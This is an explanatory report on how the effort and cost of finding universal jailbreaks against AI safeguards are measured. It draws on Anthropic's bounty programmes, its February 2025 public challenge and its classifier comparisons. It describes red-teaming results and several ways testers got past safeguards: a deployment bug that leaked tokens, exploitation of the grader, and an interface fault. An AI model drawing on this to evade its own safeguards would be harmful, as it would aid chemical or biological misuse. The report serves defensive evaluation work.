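# The measured cost of finding universal jailbreaks in frontier AI models

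## What a universal jailbreak is and how its cost is counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons, so an attacker can use it to get answers to one dangerous question after another. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have added several layers of protection. These have so far slowed skilled attackers but not stopped them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers systems released up to October 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Researchers therefore measure how much work it takes to find one, but they use several units that do not convert easily into one another.

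### How developers guard a deployed model

The oldest layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with serious harm, often by teaching it to follow a written set of principles. Refusal training is weak on its own. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites American and British government tests from 2024 in which existing models were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

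A classifier is a separate model, or a low-compute detector that reads the main model's internal state, that blocks harmful requests or answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Anthropic wrote rules about what content is permitted and forbidden, used a language model to generate synthetic examples from them, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. A jailbreak against such a system has to get past both classifiers and the model's own training. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one stops more attacks but also causes more refusals of innocent questions.

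The remaining layer works on accounts, over days and weeks. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Failed attempts can therefore lose an attacker the account, since each flag (a classifier's decision that a request or answer is harmful) brings it closer to a ban. Identity checks make a replacement account hard to get. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned of, so a jailbreak that works may soon stop working.

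Models differ in how many of these layers they have. Extra classifiers sometimes cover only one subject, and the UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for subjects other than biological misuse. Users can switch off the outer layers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A cost figure therefore applies only to the model and subject it was measured on.

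### Why one answer is rarely enough

Sharma and colleagues call a prompting approach a universal jailbreak if it reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a field and draws out detailed, specific information. An ordinary jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. They base their definition on what a non-expert would need. Someone without training cannot check a chemical protocol, so the answers have to be dependable. A long project also raises many different questions, and its practical steps require more than general knowledge.

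In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues quantify this with a simple mathematical model of a project that has N steps and fails if any step fails. A fully detailed answer gives the user a 95% chance of success at each step, an answer with half the detail gives 50%, and anything less gives 5%. With an unguarded AI model, the user completes 50 steps with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. If an attacker instead gets detailed answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones 40% of the time, a split taken from the paper's most successful tester, each step succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 is then about 2 in a million, roughly 36,000 times lower than with the unguarded model. The paper samples from the mathematical model and reports a median reduction of 100,000-fold. An attacker whose jailbreak works for only one step, with a 5% chance at each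 of the other 49, would have a negligible chance of completing the project.

This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real users can recover from some errors by asking again. If the user could spot every failure and retry each failed step once, with an independent chance of success, the same numbers would give about an 88% chance of completing the project without safeguards and 7% with them, a thirteenfold reduction. The size of the penalty for patchy coverage is therefore very uncertain, though gaps do seem to reduce the chance of success more in longer projects.

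Clymer and colleagues describe the attacker's burden as a curve, E(r), the total time a user must spend evading safeguards to get r harmful requests answered. A project that would take time t with an unguarded assistant takes t + E(r) with a guarded one, and the safeguards deter attackers who give up before then. If every question needs its own jailbreak, the curve rises with each request. With a universal jailbreak, it rises steeply once and then stays almost flat. For a user who gets the jailbreak from someone else, it hardly rises at all until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The time needed to find a jailbreak is therefore an upper limit on the time later users must spend.

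Studies differ in how strictly they define "universal". Clymer and colleagues require a mechanical way of rewriting any question that gets the same result as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 test requests in one field. A looser definition makes universal jailbreaks look cheaper, so a reported cost is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

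### Hours, queries, dollars and bounties

Collective hours are the time spent by all testers together, including those who found nothing. Finder's hours are the time spent by the person who found the jailbreak. If a hundred testers work in parallel and one succeeds after 20 hours, the finder's hours are 20 and the collective hours are 2,000. The 20 hours understate what a typical tester would need, because they come from the fastest or luckiest of the hundred. The 2,000 hours may overstate it if many of the testers were trying the same things.

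Hours are also hard to measure. Anthropic's first bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of testing. To estimate the hours, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted every block in which a tester sent at least one query. They chose the block length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 testers had reported in a survey. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It may be too high, since people tend to overstate their own hours.

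The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its own experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, and expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. These figures don't include the years the experts spent training or the time spent building any tools they reused from earlier work.

A count of queries is easier to check, because the developer's logs contain it, and it is directly relevant to the risk of a ban. But it leaves out the thinking between queries. It also treats all queries alike, though a short question and the tenth turn of a long conversation differ in price and effort.

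Multiplying the number of queries by the developer's price gives a cost in dollars. For an attack that already exists, this is the cost of running it, which can be tiny even if the attack took months to develop. Timm and colleagues calculate their dollar figures from the price per attempt, the number of candidate attacks and the number of attempts per candidate. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tooling. For anyone else, they write, the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices.

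Bounty payments are a different measure of cost because the developer sets them. Anthropic's first programme offered up to $15,000 per report and scaled the reward to the number of questions the model answered. It paid out $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for survey responses, without receiving a universal jailbreak. The total leaves out the work of everyone who earned nothing, and some winners might have done the work for less. An unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence that nobody has a jailbreak, since a person who has one may prefer to keep it or sell it elsewhere. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer monitor black-market prices and buy any jailbreak that their hypothetical lone attacker, who has less than $30,000 to spend, could conceivably afford.

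### Adding the costs up

The full cost to an attacker who starts from nothing has four parts:

total cost = development labour + search labour + (queries × price per query) + replacement of banned accounts

Development labour is the time spent building a method or its software. Search labour is the time spent applying it to a particular model until something works. In a hypothetical case, an attacker spends 40 hours building tools and 20 hours searching, at $100 an hour, sends 10,000 queries at 2 cents each, and loses ten accounts that cost $30 each to replace. The total is $4,000 + $2,000 + $200 + $300 = $6,500. Counting only the query charges would give $200. If the same tools work on a second model, a similar search there costs $2,500.

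The account term is awkward to measure because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time testing, which makes the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. A study that exempts its testers from bans and adds no penalty in effect sets the account term to zero.

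Often a study offers only two numbers: the effort an attack used and its attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests on which it obtained a harmful answer. The success rate alone hides the effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a paper on the misuse of AI agents, makes this complaint and proposes instead to measure the chance of a first jailbreak within a fixed budget of strategies and conversational turns. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper about defending models in long conversations, use a simpler ratio:

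cost per success = mean budget per target ÷ attack success rate

With N targets and a mean budget of b per target, the attacker uses N × b in total and gets N × (success rate) answers. Dividing the first by the second cancels N and leaves b / (success rate) as the average budget per success. Suppose an attack on an unguarded model uses an average of 20 queries per target and succeeds on 40% of targets, which is 50 queries per success. Against a guarded model, it uses 30 queries per target and succeeds on 5%, which is 600 queries per success, so the safeguards have increased the queries needed per success by a factor of twelve. Miah and colleagues point out that password researchers use a similar measure, the expected number of guesses before an attacker gets in.

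The ratio is unreliable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues report multipliers between 3.1 and 121.9 across seven automated attacks on a small open-weight model protected by their own defence. The highest comes from an attack that succeeded on two of 120 targets (1.7%), and a third success would have cut it to about 80. The ratio also applies to single answers. To apply it to a universal jailbreak, one would have to treat a whole field of requests as the target, and the ratio could not be calculated if no attempt succeeded.

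### What an empty test shows

A test that ends before anyone finds a jailbreak gives a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. Using the hours of the test as that bound overstates how well the safeguards work.

Suppose the chance of finding a universal jailbreak is the same in every hour, at a rate of λ finds per hour. The probability of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a find, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. For 600 hours, that means an average of at least about 200 hours per find.

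The same test cannot establish that finding a universal jailbreak takes 600 hours on average. A 600-hour test would find none 37% of the time if the average were 600 hours, and 14% of the time if it were 300. The chance falls to 5% only if the average is as low as 200 hours. The test also sets no upper limit on the average, because it would find nothing if no universal jailbreak existed.

Timm and colleagues apply this rule to candidate attacks instead of hours. If 1,000 random picks from a fixed pool of attacks all fail, then fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in the pool work, with the same confidence. Assuming a constant success rate is safe here because the picks are random, but the bound applies only to that pool.

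The rate at which human testers find jailbreaks changes over time. Their chances improve as they learn how a system reacts and build tools, but fall as they use up their easy ideas. The results of sixty people working ten hours each may therefore be a poor guide to what one person could do in 600 hours. The rate can also jump when somebody publishes a new technique, or drop when the developer patches an old one.

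The bound also assumes that testers resemble the attackers of concern. Clymer and colleagues point out that contractors can get bored, employees with shares in the company may not want to delay a release, and testers may know less about the safeguards than the public will after launch. They suggest hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying for success and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. A bounty can also give testers too little incentive. Anthropic's first programme paid out once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that its testers might have found stronger attacks with a stronger incentive.

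How skill is distributed within the group matters as much as the average. If only 5% of the 600 hours came from people with any real chance of success, only 30 hours of the test are informative, and the bound for such a person falls from 200 hours per find to 10.

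## Anthropic's first bounty and public challenge, 2024–2025

Anthropic has published the results of two large tests in which outsiders tried to jailbreak early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The first was an invitation-only bounty on a prototype, and it ended without a universal jailbreak. The second was a one-week public challenge in February 2025 on a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. It produced one universal jailbreak and one borderline case. The two tests used different classifiers, questions and rules, so the difference between their results does not reliably measure how much harder one system was to break than the other.

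### The prototype bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, which manages such programmes for software firms. The technology news site Techzine dates the bounty's start to August 2024. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, graded their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the highest scorers. Another six people were recruited by other routes, bringing the total to 405. Most had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

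Testers had to get answers to ten CBRN questions with a single jailbreak. They attacked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was guarded by classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. Anthropic told the testers how the system was built. For most of the programme it also told them which of their submitted answers had passed, and let them resubmit once. The top reward was $15,000 per report.

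Over two months the testers submitted 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 28, most because they were ineligible or off topic. None of the other 85 contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine contained more than six answers at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful tester reached six by combining several reports.

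Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A universal jailbreak has to work on the hardest question in the set, so the choice of questions affects the measured cost. The pass mark also affects it, because any of the nine best reports that answered eight questions would have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The results partly support him, since the testers did extract some harmful information. But Anthropic did reward partial success, and almost all of the $95,000 it paid out was for that.

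One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in Anthropic's deployment of the system, which let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would not care which component had failed. If the bounty is used to measure the cost of defeating the whole deployed system, it arguably produced one universal jailbreak, through a fault that Anthropic could then repair.

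### How Anthropic scored answers and counted hours

Anthropic scored submissions by comparing them with answers from a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse. This model answered each question several times, and a language model made a rubric from the technical details that most of its answers shared. A second language model counted how many of those details each submitted answer contained. An answer passed if its count was at least half the helpful-only model's average for that question. For example, if the helpful-only model averaged ten points out of twelve, a submission needed five.

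This method can overrate an answer that mentions the right terms without explaining how to carry out the procedure. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring submissions themselves, they judged many to be much less useful than the unguarded model's answers, and concluded that the best testers had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. The nine best reports therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the testers obtained. The rubric could also miss harmful content, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error.

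The usage-log estimate of 4,720 hours relies on 69 testers' reports of their own time. Anthropic paid $50 for each survey reply and told testers the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. To check the method, Sharma and colleagues split the replies at random into 45 for fitting and 24 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. They set the interval's width so that it contained the test group's reported total 90% of the time. Automated queries could have inflated the count, but removing traffic too fast for a human changed the estimate by less than 150 hours. The figure of "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is close to the bottom of the 90% interval, 3,242 hours.

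Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so the zero-finds bound gives an average of at least about 1,570 hours per find, with 95% confidence. Using the bottom of the interval for total hours lowers that minimum to about 1,080 hours, and using the top raises it to about 2,470. The hours are summed across the 183 active testers, who averaged about 26 each.

### Why the prototype could not be deployed

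The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and needed a lot of extra computing power. Anthropic had set it to favour robustness, and no company could have sold a chatbot that refused so many harmless requests. This makes the bounty weaker evidence of how much effort it takes to jailbreak a real product, because a classifier can resist more attacks simply by blocking more messages.

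Some of the protection came from the classifiers recognising attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the bounty queries against several versions of the model. The attack success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model and 14% for a model with ordinary refusal training. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. On these figures, a successful answer took about seven queries to the refusal-trained model and 200 to the model with both classifiers, a 28-fold increase. The rate was low even for the helpful-only model, probably because testers had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful.

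Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. It widened the written rules on permitted content, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It tested this version on ten chemical-weapons questions, using computer-generated attacks on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues report in the post that accompanied the paper that 86% of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. If every attempt takes the same effort, the expected effort per success rose roughly twentyfold, from about 1.2 attempts to about 23.

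This figure comes from a fixed collection of attacks, each scored on a single question, whereas a human attacker can change approach after a failure. The collection included types of attack absent from the classifiers' training data, and according to the paper, no single method of altering the prompts worked on all ten questions. But Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits, which may make the result look better than it should.

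The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the same model without classifiers. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant, although the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the bounty's wider CBRN field. That version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and stopped more of the replayed bounty attacks than the prototype had. However, nobody had designed those attacks against the new version, so the replay did not measure how well it would withstand people trying to break it.

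### The public challenge of February 2025

The challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer to determine whether the user could move on.

Anthropic offered no money at first. On 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the smaller prize was for using different jailbreaks on different levels, but Anthropic's post required only passing all eight.

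Four individuals or teams passed all eight levels of the challenge, all on the sixth and seventh days. Two more passed level seven but not level eight. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, announced the first full pass on 9 February and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another's attack borderline because the attack needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer for the last one. The remaining two had not used a universal jailbreak.

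The two announced prizes went to separate winners. Anthropic then chose to reward the other two as well, which brought the total to $55,000. The extra $25,000 was unannounced, so it could not have motivated anyone. The advertised prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000.

The time spent per jailbreak found depends on which participants are counted. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 people who passed at least one level, a filter it used to pick out people with some experience of jailbreaking. A footnote in the post gives totals for everyone who tried.

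| | Passed at least one level | All users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Collective hours | about 3,700 | more than 10,000 |
| Chats | more than 300,000 | more than 800,000 |
| Hours per universal jailbreak | about 3,700 | more than 10,000 |
| Chats per universal jailbreak | more than 300,000 | more than 800,000 |
| Payout per collective hour | about $15 | less than $5.50 |

The 339 averaged about 11 hours each and everyone else less than half an hour, so the 339 are probably the better guide to serious effort. Counting the borderline case as a second universal jailbreak would halve the effort per universal jailbreak to about 1,850 hours and 150,000 chats. The hours are approximate. Leike gave the same rounded totals on 9 February as Anthropic gave for the whole week, and the post does not explain how Anthropic estimated the hours.

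Neither Anthropic nor HackerOne reports how long the winning pair worked. The challenge lasted seven days, so the two could have spent at most 336 hours on it, less than a tenth of the 3,700 collective hours. They may, however, have used skills or methods they had developed earlier.

With only one universal jailbreak found, the average time needed to find one is also very uncertain. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, one in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours. If the prototype had also taken an average of 3,700 hours to break, 4,720 hours of testing would still have produced no universal jailbreak 28% of the time. The two tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the deployable version was weaker than the prototype or equally strong.

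Some features of the challenge made attacks easier than they would be on a commercial product. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It writes that on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and updated them when it found a weakness. The hours recorded in the challenge therefore leave out most of the effort of evading monitoring and replacing banned accounts.

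The grader itself made few errors that mattered. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, but most affected users submitted again. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader with these faults fixed would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, recalled in an interview for the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) that a fault in the interface had accepted the same earlier answer for each of the last four levels. Anthropic fixed the fault, did not count the result and sent Pliny back to the beginning.

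### What a bounty shows about price

Security economists have proposed using rewards to measure how hard a system is to break. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Schechter reasons that a claimed reward sets an upper bound on this cost, because a criminal could have bought the same vulnerability at the same price. A reward that stays on offer, unclaimed, after the developer has fixed every known vulnerability sets a lower bound, because anyone who could find another for less would have done so and collected the money.

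By this reasoning, breaking the prototype cost more than $15,000, and breaking the challenge system cost no more than $20,000. Both conclusions are uncertain, especially the first.

Schechter's lower bound assumes that people who could break the system cheaply will come forward. Schneier (1998), in the cryptography newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, had already argued that they often stay away. Skilled people have paid work, may not trust the sponsor to judge fairly and risk losing to somebody faster. Schneier put a competent codebreaker's time at a conservative $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work. At that rate, Anthropic's $15,000 would cover 120 hours for someone certain to succeed, but only 12 for someone who expected a one-in-ten chance. The average active tester spent about 26 hours. Ignoring payments for partial success, that would have been worthwhile at $125 an hour only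 for someone who expected at least a 21% chance of the full reward. Many testers presumably valued their time at less, or took part out of curiosity.

Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, made the same objection to a contest run by the music industry: nobody can tell whether anyone skilled really tried. Anthropic's records partly answer this objection. They document thousands of hours of work by mostly experienced people, which is much better evidence than an unclaimed prize alone. But they cannot show who chose not to take part. Pliny, who specialises in universal jailbreaks, declined to compete for the February prize because Anthropic would not publish the data it collected from participants. Anthropic also limited the prototype bounty to people it had invited, and it screened applicants for ethics. That is sensible for a company handing out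 access, but it excludes the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

Ozment (2004) treats Schechter's market as an auction in *Bug Auctions* and similarly argues that the size of an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because testers also face transaction costs and risk. They must learn how a product works before they can find anything, and they bear that cost whether or not they win.

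The prototype's payment scale may also have weakened the incentive. If the reward rose in equal steps, a tester who had already got the model to answer nine questions would have earned only $1,500 more for the tenth, which might have been the hardest. In that case, the unclaimed $15,000 reward is weak evidence about whether someone could find a universal jailbreak with $15,000 worth of work.

A paid claim is more informative because it proves that the jailbreak existed and shows that somebody found the attempt worth making. It is less clear that a criminal could have bought the jailbreak for $20,000. Anthropic's winners also got public credit and ran no legal risk, and someone willing to report a weakness to the developer might refuse to sell it to a stranger interested in chemical weapons. Money was also not the only motive, since people had been attacking the system for two days before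 Anthropic offered any.

Contests are cheap for their sponsors because most participants work for nothing. Only four of the 339 participants in this one were paid, so the payout of $15 per collective hour is a poor measure of the price of a jailbreaker's time. The winning pair earned $20,000, which would be about $60 an hour even if both had worked nonstop throughout the challenge, for a total of 336 hours.

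An attacker who cannot hold a public contest would also have to pay for failed searches. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, 3,700 hours would cost about $460,000, more than eight times what Anthropic paid. An attacker who already knew the winning pair could succeed would pay for at most 336 hours, or $42,000.

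## Anthropic's comparison of four classifier systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of Anthropic's systems. It gives the most detailed public figures for classifiers that ran on live traffic, unlike those in the February 2025 challenge, which were never used in a real product. Outside testers found about 19 serious weaknesses per million queries in the oldest system and 5 per million in the newest, which needs 3.5% as much computing power. The counts behind these rates are so small that the ranking is uncertain. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks in one system where the bounty's testers had found none.

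### How the systems work and what they cost to run

The oldest system uses two separate classifiers, as in Anthropic's 2025 paper. One checks the request, and a smaller one checks the answer without seeing the request. Further testing showed that this design is weak against harmful answers that look harmless without the request.

The exchange classifier closes that gap. It is a single classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, that reads the request and then reads the answer as it is generated, with the request still in context. It costs 50% more to run than the separate classifiers because a larger model reads every answer.

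The two-stage system reduces compute by screening all traffic with a small classifier, which passes about 10% of exchanges to a second classifier roughly three times its size. Only the second can block an answer, so the first can have a higher false-positive rate.

The production system replaces the lightweight classifier with an internal detector. The detector takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the detector's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

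Simple arithmetic reproduces most of the reduction in compute. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system takes 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units, and the production system takes about 0.055. The two-stage system therefore uses about eight times as much compute as the production system, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

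| System | Model it guarded | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic estimates that the production system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Scaling up that rounded figure gives an added cost of about 8% for the two-stage system, nearly 30% for the separate classifiers and a little over 40% for the exchange classifier.

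None of the systems resists jailbreaks by refusing a large share of requests, as the 2024 prototype partly did. Anthropic set the thresholds of the separate classifiers, the exchange classifier and the larger classifier in the two-stage system so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the production system, it measured refusals by running the classifiers in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025.

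The announcement describes the production system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points measured for the early 2025 version. Compared with the separate classifiers, the drop is about a third. The production system refused more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system, so slightly stricter blocking may explain some of its apparent strength. But the traffic came from different models and dates, which could also account for the difference in refusal rates.

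### Weaknesses found per query

Testers had to get answers to eight CBRN questions with one jailbreak. Anthropic graded the answers much as it had in its first bounty, with the same pass mark. The paper's main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, meaning attacks that pass on more than five of the eight questions. By FAR.AI's 75% threshold, all 21 vulnerabilities in the table below would count as universal jailbreaks. The last column counts only the attacks that passed on all eight.

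| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval for the rate | Passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. If the expected number of finds is μ, the probability of one or none is e^(−μ)(1 + μ). For a system with one find, the upper limit is the μ at which this probability falls to 2.5%, which is 5.57. The lower limit is 0.025, where the probability of at least one find, 1 − e^(−μ), falls to 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 0.198 million queries gives the production system's range of 0.1 to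 28.1 per million.

All four intervals contain every rate from 10.0 to 20.5 per million, so the four systems could be equally strong, though the overlap does not prove it. A direct comparison is more informative. The separate classifiers and the production system had 14 finds combined in 893,000 queries. If the two were equally hard to break, the production system would have one find or none about 15% of the time by chance.

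The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is a little stronger. The three systems that do this had eight finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 4.5% of the time. This is still only moderate evidence, because the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

There is almost no statistical evidence that the production system is stronger than the two designs before it. At the combined rate of the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, 198,000 queries would produce at most one find about 48% of the time. The safer reading is that Anthropic made its classifiers take far less compute to run without a detectable loss of strength.

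These calculations treat each find as independent. If one tester submitted several related attacks on the separate classifiers, the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the access for other purposes. This rule would also exclude a skilled tester who rarely triggered the classifiers. A stricter system also puts more users above the 5% threshold, which lowers its measured rate even if it is no harder to break.

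Replayed attacks provide some separate support for the production design. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testing, an internal detector missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Anthropic tuned the combination on the same data it used for testing, although equal weights did nearly as well. On its own, the detector flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

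### Hours per jailbreak

Testers also reported how long their attacks took to develop. The four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers took 27 hours on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production system took 30 hours.

The figures for the two older systems are for attacks that passed on all eight questions, while those for the two newer ones are for attacks that passed on at least six. Passing on six should normally take less time than passing on all eight. But testers needed 33 hours to pass on at least six with the two-stage system, compared with 27 hours to pass on all eight with the separate classifiers, which hints that the work had become harder. The 100-hour figure is one person's estimate, and another tester might have needed far more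 or far less time.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. This is very weak evidence that the system was harder to break, because it comes from a single discovery. If two systems were equally hard to break, the fastest of 13 discoveries on one would come sooner than a single discovery on the other in 13 cases out of 14.

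Finder's hours can also stay about the same while a system becomes much harder to break. Suppose every tester gives up after 50 hours. On a harder system fewer testers succeed, but each one who does still reports less than 50 hours. The extra effort shows up in the hours of the testers who failed, which finder's hours exclude.

The paper also estimates that participants spent a total of 1,736 hours on the production system, using the method from Anthropic's first bounty with activity grouped into five-minute blocks. The finder's 30 hours are 1.7% of that total. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, the finder's time was worth $3,750 and all participants' time was worth $217,000.

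Both figures are for an attack that fell short of a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition. One high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 310 to 69,000 hours per find, on average. No universal jailbreaks were found, so the zero-finds bound gives an average of at least about 580 hours for each. The prototype's minimum was higher, at 1,570 hours, only because its bounty lasted longer, so the difference is not evidence that the production system is weaker.

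### What else changed between the tests

The guarded model changed twice across Anthropic's four tests, so they were not a controlled experiment. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4 hardly matters, because the 2025 paper found that a system's strength depends mostly on the strength of its classifiers. That is plausible for classifiers that are separate models, but less convincing for the production system, whose detector reads the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and might work better or worse on another model.

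Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions for the two newer systems. The questions in the first bounty varied so much in difficulty that replacing half of them could easily change the rate by a factor of two.

The bounty terms changed at the same time, and the changes pull in different directions:

- Anthropic gave testers the old questions and their rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Both changes should have produced more finds, in which case the falling rate understates the improvement.
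- It replaced credits for queries with free access. Testers who pay nothing per query may send more of them for each idea, which lowers the rate per query without making the system any stronger.
- It cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. A tester with six answers then had less reason to submit them, though six are enough for a high-risk vulnerability.

Anthropic also multiplied the payment by 1.05 for each answer that had at least 75% of the detail in an unguarded model's answer. If the multipliers compound, eight such answers would raise a payment by about 48%. This rewards testers for continuing after they reach the pass mark, which the first bounty did not do.

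The effect of testers' experience is harder to account for. Testers who return for a later system know more about Anthropic's classifiers. But Anthropic has trained classifiers on some testers' conversations, so a newer system is most likely to block the approaches those testers know best. A newcomer who uses different approaches might do better or worse than those testers.

The most serious problem for the comparison is that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system. The paper reports this in a footnote, which says the jailbreaks "required substantial effort and automated tools" but gives no hours or costs. The paper does not name the experts, although its acknowledgements thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and FAR.AI for testing various versions.

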